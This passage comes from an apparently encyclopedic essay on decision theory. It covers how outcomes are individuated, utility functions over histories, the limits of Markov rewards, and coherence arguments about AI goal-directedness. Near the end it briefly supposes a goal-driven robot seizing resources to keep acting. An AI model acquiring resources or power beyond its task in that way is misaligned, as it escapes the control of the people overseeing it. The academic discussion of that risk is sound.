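Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, defends a redescription that also covers her. If she cares about the risk she took, he would include that risk in the outcome, so that winning nothing in a coin toss differs from getting nothing for certain. According to the encyclopedia's entry, most contemporary authors also let a consequence include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to her. Expected utility can then reproduce her valuation of the coin toss. If winning $100 in the toss has a utility of 82 and winning nothing has 0, the average is 41. The average is also 41 if the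 utilities are 100 and −18, so her valuation doesn't show whether the risk makes winning less good or losing worse.

The disappointment account is easier to test than Pettigrew's redescription, because it can accommodate fewer choices. Suppose the money will go to strangers who will never learn about the gamble, and the person choosing will never learn the result. If she still chooses A and D, disappointment can't be the reason, because nobody would feel it. Those choices wouldn't count against Pettigrew's redescription, because she would have taken the same risk whether or not anyone was disappointed.

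### Broome's emptiness problem

Broome asked of such redescriptions, "Where will it all end?" Filipović illustrates the worry with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He thinks Fiat a good investment when the alternative is Renault, but hates the idea of it when the alternative is Volkswagen. His preferences seem to be circular for no good reason. Yet an observer can split Fiat into "Fiat when Renault was on offer" and "Fiat when Volkswagen was on offer", as Maurice's observer split home. The observer can then rank the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second, without a cycle.

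Broome concluded that if people may split outcomes without limit, transitivity rules out nothing, because any choices can be described so that they are transitive. He used this conclusion against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But someone with these preferences can reply that A when the alternative is B is a different outcome from A when the alternative is C. If this reply is always allowed, the moderate Humean can't object to any pattern of actual choices. Broome therefore argued that she must either accept every such pattern or accept that rationality limits which differences between outcomes can justify a preference, and so stop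 being a Humean.

Broome asked what rationality requires, but an observer who only wants to explain behaviour faces a similar problem. The observer learns nothing about Herb from the claim that he maximises utility if it would have been true whatever he had bought. The claim is informative only if something limits how the observer may describe the outcomes. Suppose the return Herb expects from a company's shares doesn't depend on which alternative he is offered. An observer who decides in advance that only the return matters can then discover that Herb's choices don't maximise any utility function of the returns he expects.

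### The loss of evidence

Splitting outcomes also makes their utilities harder to measure. No one can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and the version of home he gets by turning down Rome, because staying at home is the cowardly version whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Filipović attributes this point to the philosopher James Dreier. The utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 rank the non-cowardly version of home above mountaineering, but the observer inferred this ranking from transitivity, and Maurice can't confirm it by choosing.

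When the description of each outcome includes the menu it was offered on, no choice compares outcomes from different menus. Maurice's three menus then give six outcomes, which have 720 possible rankings without ties. Ninety of these rankings fit his choices, and 90 would have fitted each of the other seven possible patterns of choice. A utility function that fits his choices will still fit if the observer adds 1,000 to the utilities of both outcomes on just one menu. If each option had been described the same way on every menu and Maurice's choices had been transitive, only one ranking would have fitted them.

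Lotteries can't restore the missing comparisons. To find where Rome lies between the two versions of home, the observer would have to offer Maurice a choice between Rome and a lottery with those two versions as its prizes. But if he took the lottery, he would be at home after choosing between Rome and a lottery, which is a new outcome, different from either prize.

A coarser split preserves more of the evidence. Suppose that winning nothing is equally disappointing whenever the agent has given up a sure $2,400, whatever the odds were. The observer can then find d by varying the odds. If she is indifferent between a sure $2,400 and a 34/35 chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, d must be −10, because 34/35 × 25 + 1/35 × (−10) = 24. But if the disappointment may differ from one menu to the next, the observer learns only how disappointed she would be on this menu, and nothing about d in the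 Allais choices.

Savage requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which calls for comparisons that are even harder to obtain. The assignments include constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. One constant act would give her nothing after she had refused a sure $2,400, and another would give her nothing when no sure prize had been on offer. She could never face a choice between these two acts, because no menu can both include and exclude a sure $2,400.

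Filipović points out that people rarely face constant acts as practical choices, so Savage's theory already relied on preferences of this kind. With ordinary outcomes, though, an observer can come close to a constant act by promising £10 whatever the weather. When outcomes include the menu, their descriptions rule out many of the comparisons. Savage's uniqueness result still holds for an agent whose complete ranking satisfies his axioms, but an observer can no longer infer that ranking from her choices. Maurice may be able to imagine whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly, but the observer would have to rely on what he says.

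## Which differences between outcomes may a utility function respect?

According to Buchak's *Decision Theory* (2016), most philosophers accept that an observer can't be free to split outcomes at will. A rule can either forbid splits made without good enough grounds, or allow them but require both versions of the outcome to have the same utility. Buchak notes that the two are equivalent for most purposes. Maurice's choices among home, Rome and mountaineering formed a cycle, which his observer removed by separating staying home after turning down Rome from staying home after turning down a climb. The cycle returns if both versions of staying home must have the same utility.

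Philosophers disagree about when two versions of an outcome may have different utilities. Some think it depends on whether it is rational to care about the difference, and others on whether the agent actually cares about it.

### Broome's justifiers

Under Broome's principle of individuation, two outcomes are distinct exactly when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, he suggests, people may split outcomes however they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. As Filipović explains, a fact can be a justifier for Broome if it makes an outcome better or worse. If it is cowardly to stay home when one could be climbing, that makes staying home worse, and Maurice may rank staying home when he could be climbing differently from staying home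 when he couldn't.

A Humean, who thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, can't accept a requirement of indifference. Take Herb, the investor whose choices among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen shares formed a cycle. If rationality requires him to be indifferent between owning Fiat shares after turning down Renault and owning them after turning down Volkswagen, then he is irrational if he prefers one to the other, whatever else he prefers. The principle of individuation raises the same problem for a Humean, even though it concerns only descriptions, because nobody can apply it without first deciding which preferences would be rational.

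Moderate Humeans have one other way to criticise Herb. *Can a Humean be moderate?* describes a constraint on means and ends: someone who prefers the result of A to the result of B, and has no preference between A and B for their own sake, shouldn't prefer B. If Herb cares only about the return, his shares are just a means to it, so he shouldn't choose the ones he expects to earn less. But if he says he also cares which company he turned down, a moderate Humean can no longer criticise his choice.

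Broome's main difficulty is saying which facts are justifiers. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that cowardice plays no part. Instead, Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a trip to the mountains. To know whether feeling silly makes staying home worse, we need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about it, but for Broome that depends on whether it makes the outcome worse. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen shouldn't count too. If it doesn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

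The differences that a utility function is allowed to respect may also vary from place to place. Filipović points out that whether a choice is cowardly, and how much that matters, depends on context, including culture. If so, one person could be rational and another irrational even though they make the same choices for the same reasons.

Broome's rule creates a further problem for an observer who wants to predict behaviour. Suppose Herb's hatred is real and lasting, but isn't a justifier. He will go on choosing Volkswagen over Fiat and Fiat over Renault. An observer who follows Broome can't represent these choices with a utility function, although a function that splits Fiat would predict them correctly. Buchak compares rules like Broome's to a principle of charity, under which an interpreter sees a distinction in someone's choices only if it would be rational to make it. Such a rule helps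 the observer only if people mostly care about what they have reason to care about.

### Dreier's preferences that no choice can reveal

James Dreier wanted to keep the Humean view. In *Rational preference* (1996), he hopes that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and says that it must be a large part of any Humean account. His rule allows an observer to distinguish two outcomes if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them, whether or not that preference is reasonable.

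Some of these preferences concern choices that nobody could face, such as the choice between mountaineering and the version of home in which Maurice has turned down Rome. Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine staying home without the cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to climbing. If he would, splitting home removes the cycle. If he would still rather climb, his preferences form a cycle even after the split, so transitivity still rules something out. Dreier also counts Maurice as irrational if he hasn't noticed that his choices form a cycle, or has noticed but doesn't care about the relation between climbing and staying home.

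Mamou offers two counterexamples. The first is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice because she loves skiing and gets homesick in Rome. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay home than ski, even if the alternative to staying home had been Rome. She therefore fails the test that Maurice passes, although her choices make sense. Mamou concludes that a person can be rational without passing it.

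Alanis is like Mauricette except that she greatly enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She would rather stay home after turning down Rome than go skiing, so she passes. But Mamou argues that this doesn't justify her choices, because her homesickness in Rome is what makes them circular, and the question was about home. Passing therefore isn't sufficient either. Her answer could also mislead an observer into taking her for another Maurice. The observer would then expect her to go to Rome, where she would be homesick, if all three options were available.

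Dreier could reply that the observer should ask about every pair of outcomes. Mauricette is homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home, so the observer may split Rome instead of home, which removes the cycle. Mamou accepts that such an amendment is possible but objects that it requires too much of the agent. If three options are offered in pairs and each may differ with the alternative, the agent has six outcomes and 15 pairs of outcomes to compare. Only three of these pairs are choices that the agent could face. With ten options there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 are possible choices.

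Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test. Herb could rank Volkswagen shares below Fiat shares obtained after turning down Renault, but above Fiat shares obtained after turning down Volkswagen. His choices seem just as circular if he has these preferences, and someone who chose in any other cycle could also have preferences that pass the test. This is a serious objection to Dreier's account of rationality. It matters less to an observer who only wants to know whether Herb has these preferences, since he might not.

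As Buchak explains, it matters who supplies the preferences that no choice can reveal. If the observer may fill them in, the observer can always choose ones that fit the agent's behaviour, so the agent can never fail to maximise utility. If they are up to the agent, the observer has to learn about them from what the agent says or from other evidence about the agent's mind.

### Pettit's properties

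In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, Philip Pettit (1991) traced preferences to the properties of the options. In Buchak's version of his rule, outcomes differ if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Mamou illustrates Pettit's view with John, who wants to go to the cinema but would disappoint his mother by going, because she wants to spend the evening with him. John both wants to go and doesn't want to, because going has one property that he likes and another that he dislikes.

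For example, an observer might give Maurice −1 for being bored, −2 for being frightened and −3 for being a coward, and add up whatever applies. Maurice then chooses home (0) over Rome (−1), and Rome over mountaineering (−2). When the choice is between mountaineering and home, staying home is cowardly and scores −3, so he goes mountaineering. The same numbers predict that he will go to Rome if all three are available. For Mauricette, the observer could use 1 for skiing, 2 for being in Rome and −3 for being homesick. These numbers fit her three choices, but predict that she will go skiing if all three are available.

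The observer can make such predictions only if there is a limit on which properties count. "Chosen when the alternative was Volkswagen" is also a property, and if Herb dislikes it, Pettit's rule lets the observer split Fiat into two outcomes. If the observer may use a separate such property for every option on every menu, any choices will fit some utility function.

Filipović considers a ban on properties that merely mention the alternative, and shows that Herb can get round it. Suppose Herb believes that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. The observer can then split Fiat by a property with some content, but that property seems just as poor a reason. Pettit's rule therefore needs a further rule about which properties matter. Pettit thought that decision theory had to take its rule for identifying outcomes from folk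 psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Mamou finds no explicit argument for this.

The way people explain their actions gives some support for starting from properties. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that ordinary explanations mention simple desires, such as a desire to drink coffee. Decision theory instead needs preferences about detailed situations, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Thoma argues that it is often implausible that people have preferences this detailed, even when they act deliberately and for reasons. She would treat decision-theoretic preferences as descriptions of choices and infer the simpler desires from patterns in those preferences.

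If Thoma is right, Dreier's test often relies on preferences that people don't have. Maurice may firmly dislike cowardice without having any view about two versions of a weekend at home. If asked which he preferred, he could make up an answer, but it would be poor evidence of why he chose as he did.

Simple desires also have drawbacks. *Rational Powers in Action II* gives the example of someone who prefers fresh apples to pears but would take a succulent pear over a dry, low-quality fresh apple. However carefully she restates her preference, someone can find another exception. The observer therefore needs to know which properties matter and how much each one matters, and may never have a complete list of them.

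The agent's desires might not determine the weights either. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that we should use people's desires for features of outcomes, not their preferences between whole outcomes, to judge whether they take the best means to their ends. But she finds that the same desires may permit several rankings of outcomes. Someone who wants both comfort and adventure, and has never decided how much of one she would give up for the other, could choose a comfortable weekend or an adventurous one without going against her desires. An observer could then learn little from her choices on one weekend about her choices on the next.

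### Outcomes that include everything the agent cares about

Mamou denies that decision theory needs a rule for splitting outcomes. Savage required a description to leave out nothing relevant, and Mamou holds that anyone who states a decision problem is also claiming to have met this requirement. For example, textbooks describe bets on the colour of a ball by their payoffs, which assumes that the person doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. Maurice may say that the outcomes are home, Rome and mountaineering, or he may split home into two outcomes, but he can't claim that both descriptions contain exactly what matters to him. His preferences are inconsistent if the three-outcome description is right, but not if the four-outcome one is.

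On Mamou's view, Broome uses decision theory and moderate Humeanism outside their scope, because both apply only once the outcomes are fixed. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to fix them. A moderate Humean could then accept limits on redescription without calling any preference irrational. Mamou concedes that someone might still argue against Humeanism at the stage where the outcomes are fixed.

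In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. When the policies were described by how many people would be saved, most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were described by how many would die, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. The two pairs of policies lead to the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities, so researchers usually call these choices inconsistent. Mamou notes that they are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same outcome to the people choosing.

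Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank propositions, allows both of Maurice's descriptions. The value of staying home is the average value of its cowardly and non-cowardly versions, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. If these have utilities of 0 and 3 and he thinks them equally likely, staying home is worth 1.5, between Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1. But Mamou argues that this doesn't settle which description applied when Maurice chose, and Maurice can still say that he was never choosing plain "home".

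Filipović objects that Herb can use the same defence. Herb cares which shares he turned down, so a description that includes everything he cares about will split Fiat into different outcomes depending on what he rejected. To prevent this, Mamou's separate theory would have to exclude some of the things agents care about. That theory, rather than the requirement that nothing relevant be left out, would then settle which outcomes count as different.

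Faria (2016) argues in *Time, Hope, and Independence* that some of what people care about belongs to the whole course of action rather than to an outcome. For example, someone might put off learning a test result because she values the time during which she can still hope. An observer could add "after a month of hope" to every possible result, but Faria would keep the results as they are and let utility depend explicitly on when the uncertainty ends. Faria doesn't think any argument can fully refute redescribing outcomes, because it always seems possible to explain a conflict away. She argues that for some motives the alternative model is more attractive overall.

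### Lewis on charity and naturalness

The philosopher David Lewis faced the same problem on a larger scale. He wanted to know what makes it true that a person has certain beliefs and desires, given everything she does. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) he included the principle that people maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs and desires. Buchak reports that he thought this principle was close to true by definition.

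But people sometimes act against their own beliefs and desires. Buchak suggests that the interpreter look for the set of consistent preferences closest to the agent's actual ones, and treat the remaining differences as mistakes. If someone runs at seven on most mornings but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, we say that she prefers to exercise in the morning, rather than inventing a special outcome for the mornings when she overslept. This is an alternative to splitting outcomes, but it requires a measure of closeness. Buchak mentions three: the fewest changes to the agent's preferences, the values that the agent would endorse when thinking clearly, and the best fit with other facts about her psychology, such as what she says.

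Even when behaviour contains no mistakes, bizarre desires can fit it as well as ordinary ones. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis compared a person who wants a long life with one who wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If both know that they were born on a Tuesday, they have no reason to act differently. Lewis answered that interpretation is also subject to a principle of charity, which favours desires and beliefs that would be reasonable given the life the person has lived. The principle creates a presumption that further evidence can overturn.

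Lewis explained part of this presumption by appeal to natural properties. Things that share a natural property are alike in some respect, whereas things that share an artificial one may have only its definition in common. He thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. Wanting a long life is a more natural desire than wanting a long life except on Mondays, so an interpreter should attribute the first desire unless there is evidence against it.

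A critic can reply that nobody observes naturalness in behaviour. The two people born on a Tuesday behave alike, so the interpreter must decide that one desire is more natural before looking at what they do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already shown how much this judgement may depend on the words one starts with. He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "Grue" looks artificial to us, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a complicated definition for "green".

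Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others whatever words anyone uses. On his view, the interpreter tries to get the ranking right rather than stipulating it, which answers the charge that naturalness is arbitrary. But this doesn't help an observer whose only evidence is choices, because the ranking has to come from another source, such as physics or metaphysics.

Naturalness may also fail to distinguish Maurice from Herb. Neither "cowardly" nor "bought when Volkswagen shares were on offer" has a short definition in terms of mass and charge, and it isn't obvious which definition would be longer. Lewis would need the rest of his principle of charity to favour the explanation by cowardice, and he would then rely, as Broome does, on a view about what it is reasonable to want. Measures of formal simplicity are meant to avoid such judgements by comparing the lengths of descriptions,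 but they too require a choice of language.

### What the observer has to supply

The table compares what each approach needs besides choices, and what it implies for Herb.

| Approach | What the observer needs besides choices | May the observer split Herb's Fiat shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | A theory of which facts make outcomes better or worse | Only if his hatred of the idea is a justifier |
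| Dreier | The agent's preferences between outcomes that no menu could offer together | Yes, if he has those preferences |
| Pettit | The properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid, and how much each matters | Yes, if he dislikes a property that only one version has |
| Mamou | A separate theory of how to represent the agent's problem | Decision theory doesn't settle it |
| Lewis | A ranking of properties by naturalness, and a view of what is reasonable to want | Not without further evidence about him |

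How easily the observer can get this information depends on the agent. Thoma (2021) notes that researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A pigeon can't report what it would prefer in a situation that could never arise, so Dreier's test is of little use. It is also unclear what a pigeon has reason to value. But an experimenter can vary the colour of a light or the amount of grain and see which changes affect the pigeon's choices, so Pettit's approach is easier to use in such cases, provided the experimenter decides beforehand which properties to vary.

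Filipović doubts that any rule of this kind will succeed. Rules based on what the agent cares about allow too many distinctions, because an agent who ranks an outcome in two places usually has some reason, and the observer can always use that reason to split the outcome. Rules that exclude some of the agent's concerns need a further theory of what people may care about. He suggests giving up finer descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. An observer could then expect Herb's purchases to be transitive, because he is investing for a return, without expecting the same of Maurice's holidays. But no utility function on home, Rome and mountaineering would fit Maurice's choices, so the observer would have to describe what Maurice wants in some other way.

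## How does a utility function over histories make any policy optimal?

An observer can fit any choice from a menu by giving 1 to whatever the agent takes, and the same trick works for behaviour over time. An agent's policy may depend on the whole history so far, so the observer lets utility depend on the whole history too. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a simple recipe. Let π be a policy that picks a single action after every history. For any history h and action a, define

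U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 if not.

The agent collects this amount at every step, and following π earns the maximum each time.

Suppose a woman walks to a café on dates that are prime numbers and stays in on all others. A utility function over histories can give her 1 for walking on the 7th and 1 for staying in on the 8th, so she maximises utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this. Shah points out that most of them concern lotteries, and that in a deterministic world they require only that preferences over outcomes be transitive. An observer can meet that requirement by ranking the history the agent brings about above the others. Shah concluded that an AI system need not pursue goals just because someone can describe it as maximising utility. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

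Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already used a similar function for a different purpose. They wanted to show that some reward function could, in principle, make an AI system behave as its user intends. If the system gets a reward every few steps exactly when its history so far shows only the intended behaviour, an optimal policy will always behave as intended. They called this example trivial and warned that, in practice, a learned model of the reward might be unable to represent such a function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise badly.

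### When the agent can end the run

Shah's function works if every run has the same number of steps, or if runs never end and later amounts are discounted. A commenter on his post, who had co-written the earlier paper, noticed that it can fail when the agent's actions determine how long the run lasts.

Suppose a card player's policy is to leave the game at once but, if she ever plays a hand, to play two more and then leave. The table shows what she collects if she follows this policy from the start, and what she collects if she first departs from it by playing one hand and then follows it.

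| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | Leaves: 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Plays a hand first | Plays: 0 | Plays: 1 | Plays: 1 | Leaves: 1 | 3 |

She does better by breaking her policy once, because this gives her three more chances to follow it. Discounting makes leaving at once better only if the discount factor is below about 0.54. With a factor of 0.9, playing first is still worth 2.44.

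The commenter's remedy is to pay nothing after the first deviation:

U*(h, a) is 1 if a and every earlier action in h are the actions π takes, and 0 otherwise.

The card player still gets 1 if she leaves at once, but if she plays a hand, she now gets 0 for that hand and everything after it.

We can prove that U* makes π optimal by comparing π with any other policy σ, assuming that expected totals are finite, either because runs have a maximum length or because of discounting. As long as σ has taken the same actions as π, both policies lead to the same histories with the same probabilities and have collected the same amount. Once σ first acts differently, it collects nothing from that step on, while π collects 1 at that step and never less than 0 later. So π has a higher expected total than σ if there is any chance that σ will deviate, and the same expected total if there is none. The proof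 allows the environment to be random and requires only that π doesn't randomise.

One drawback of U* is that every action is optimal once the agent has deviated from the policy. If the card player has already played a hand, she loses nothing under U* by playing all night, although her policy was to play two more and leave. An observer can avoid this by giving the agent 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this penalty in a related proof. Leaving at once gives the card player 0, and playing first gives her −1. Following the policy adds 0 however long the run lasts, so she can't gain by prolonging it. Under this function, the policy's action is the only optimal one after every history, including histories that the policy would never produce.

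### Policies that randomise

Suppose someone plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. If the three actions have utilities x, y and z, her expected utility is (x + y + z)/3. An average can't exceed the largest of its numbers, so randomising is optimal only if all three are equal, and then always playing rock is optimal too. Skalse and Abate use this game to show a limit on what rewards on states can express, and utility over histories has the same limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to histories, and in that theorem a lottery's utility is still an average of its outcomes' utilities.

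The observer can still make a randomising policy tie for best by giving 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to the rest. But then any other policy that takes only those actions is equally good. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator may take any available action at any time, so it maximises expected utility only under a utility function that makes all policies equally good.

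An even richer description avoids the tie. Suppose the player rolls a die before each round and plays rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, and scissors on 5 or 6. If the history includes the roll, her policy is deterministic and the penalty function makes it the only optimal one. But the function rewards following this particular rule. Someone who played rock on 5 or 6 and scissors on 1 or 2 would be just as unpredictable to an opponent, but would get a lower total.

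We can also avoid the tie by not assuming that the agent always chooses the best option. In the exponential model described earlier, the agent is only more likely to choose better options, so if it plays each of the three actions a third of the time, we can infer that they are equally good.

### What rewards on states and actions can't express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Researchers usually assume that this reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action, and sometimes on the next state. A Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy takes one fixed action in each state. Cao and colleagues, for example, do this by rewarding the observed actions. A Markov reward can fail when the agent's action depends on the past, or when several policies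 should be optimal and others should not.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of an instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. Two states and two actions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the woman walks back and forth between her home and the café, keeping to the left or the right of the path on each leg. She doesn't mind which side she takes, as long as it is always the same. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b on the way out, and c and d on the way back. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round trip is worth:

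| Way out | Way back | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a + 0.9c |
| Right | Right | b + 0.9d |
| Left | Right | a + 0.9d |
| Right | Left | b + 0.9c |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so they can't both be higher than the last two. If always left and always right are both optimal, the mixtures must also be optimal. Longer walks repeat the same round trip, which multiplies all four values by the same number.

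Abel and colleagues prove this for an equivalent task, in which the agent should take each action in exactly one of the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns either task into the other. They also show that changing the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't help.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and a policy must be optimal exactly when it keeps to the lists. For the walker, each leg has three possible lists (left, right, or either), which makes nine combinations. Her four policies form 15 non-empty sets, so no Markov reward can single out the remaining six. One of these contains the two consistent policies, another contains the two mixtures, and the other four each leave out a single policy.

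Some of these limits disappear if the acceptable policies needn't be equally good. For example, a reward of 1 for each leg on which the walker keeps left ranks always keeping right below the other three policies, although those three then have different totals. But no reward can capture the walker's preference for consistency, because the equal sums in the table prevent both consistent policies from ranking above both mixtures. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every kind of environment they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

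### Adding the past to the state

The walker's problem disappears if the state also records which side she took first. She can then get 1 on the first leg whichever side she takes, and on each later leg 1 for taking that same side and 0 for taking the other. Always left and always right are then worth 10 each, while each mixture is worth 5.26. The reward is still Markov, because it depends only on the present state and action, but the state now includes a fact about the past.

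Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences over histories need such additions. They start from a utility function u on histories, whose existence follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The reward for each step can then be the resulting change in u. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

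A reward that depends only on the latest step requires one more axiom. Adding the same step to the front of two possible histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the added step. An earlier step may weaken or remove a preference about what follows, but can't reverse it. The walker violates this axiom when the state doesn't record which side she kept to on the way out. She prefers to keep left on the way back if she kept left on the way out, but prefers to keep right if she kept right.

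Risk aversion can also make the best choice depend on past rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Suppose she values a run at the square root of its total reward, ignoring discounting. If she has nothing so far, the certain 5 has a value of 2.24 and the gamble an expected value of 1.66, so she refuses the gamble. If she has already collected 100, the values are 10.25 for the certain 5 and 10.27 for the gamble, so she takes it. A Markov reward can't make both choices strictly best unless the state records how much she has collected.

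Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. So no Markov reward has totals that are the square roots of another's, unless those totals never vary. They note that this can fail in an environment where many sequences are impossible, such as a tree, where only one path leads to each state and so the state determines the whole history.

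### What each description rules out

A utility function that depends only on the state is more restrictive than a Markov reward on states and actions. Suppose the woman can stay or walk at each of two places, and that each moment is worth x at home and y at the café. If x and y differ, she should go to the place worth more and stay there. Of the four policies that fix an action for each place, two (always walking and always staying put) are therefore optimal only if x and y are equal. If utility may also depend on the action, each of the four can be the only optimal policy, as always walking is when she gets a large enough reward for walking.

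The last column of the table gives a policy that is optimal after every history only if some other policy is equally good.

| Utility may depend on | Policies that can be uniquely optimal | A policy that can only tie |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Some, such as going to the café and staying there | Walking back and forth |
| The state and the action | Any that takes one fixed action in each state | Keeping to whichever side she took first |
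| The state, the action and the side she took first | Also keeping to that side | Changing sides on the day after rain |
| The whole history and the action | Any that doesn't randomise | Playing rock, paper and scissors at random |

If a policy counts as optimal even when others do equally well, saying that an agent maximises utility rules out no policy under any of these descriptions, because a constant utility function makes every policy optimal. If the policy must be the only optimal one, a suitable utility function on states may not exist, even in a world with two places and two actions. When utility may depend on the whole history, only randomising policies lack a suitable utility function, and many of those have one once the history includes the random draw.

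Even a full record of states and actions leaves out what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, an observer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But the same state may allow a return in one environment and not in another, so no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Using the full history doesn't solve this, because a walker who crosses a bridge and never turns back leaves the same record whether or not she could have returned. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would have to add the available routes to the description, much as the outcome for Sen's guest had to include the fruit left for her host.

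## Do coherence arguments still constrain behaviour if histories can carry utility?

Any policy that doesn't randomise is optimal for some utility function over histories. This is awkward for coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent will lose things it values unless its preferences fit some utility function. The best known is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple. A trader sells her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, and finally an apple for the banana and a cent. She has an apple again, but is three cents poorer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that this is a loss by her own standard because she wants all three kinds of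 fruit and could have bought more with the money. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

The money pump assumes that only the fruit and the money matter to the woman. Suppose instead that she enjoys the sequence of swaps and would pay five cents for it. She paid three, so by her own standard she is two cents better off. Her utility needn't depend on the whole history, either. Suppose she gets five cents' worth of pleasure each from having a cherry at one o'clock, a banana at two and an apple at three. Swapping in time for each brings her 15 cents' worth for three cents, while keeping the apple all along would bring her only five cents' worth. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more familiar case. An airline that sells someone a flight to Paris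 and then a flight home hasn't pumped money out of her if she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

### Shah's conclusion

Shah's conclusion is about what follows from the theorems alone. We can't deduce that an agent pursues goals just from knowing that it is intelligent, or that someone can model it as maximising expected utility. We also need some fact about the agent or about how people build such agents. Grace suggested replacing "imply" in Shah's title with "entail", because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make more likely". The post is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

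Shah gives three examples of agents without goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, one for each history. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. One reader objected that the robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah answered that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might do that, but his robot isn't trying to do anything. The two robots could behave alike until something threatened to break them, so an observer who had only seen them twitch couldn't tell which was dangerous.

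Shah thinks people are likely to build AI systems with goals, and that a system with a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe. He accepts that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should make decisions. He also expects an agent that explicitly calculates with a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He objects only when people present the danger from AI as a mathematical result, because the argument depends on other premises that they need to state and defend.

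Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, reviewed the post about a year after it appeared and agreed that the theorems don't imply goals, but doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed they did. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky assumed that an agent has goals and argued that expected utility is then the right way to model it. If so, the money pump provides no evidence that an agent has goals. Kosoy had other reasons for studying agents with goals. Kosoy considers them simpler to understand than agents with weaker goals, and expects them to outperform systems that learn to plan only by imitating people. The second reason is a forecast about technology, and Shah was less sure that a useful system must carry out plans itself.

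### Ngo on states and trajectories

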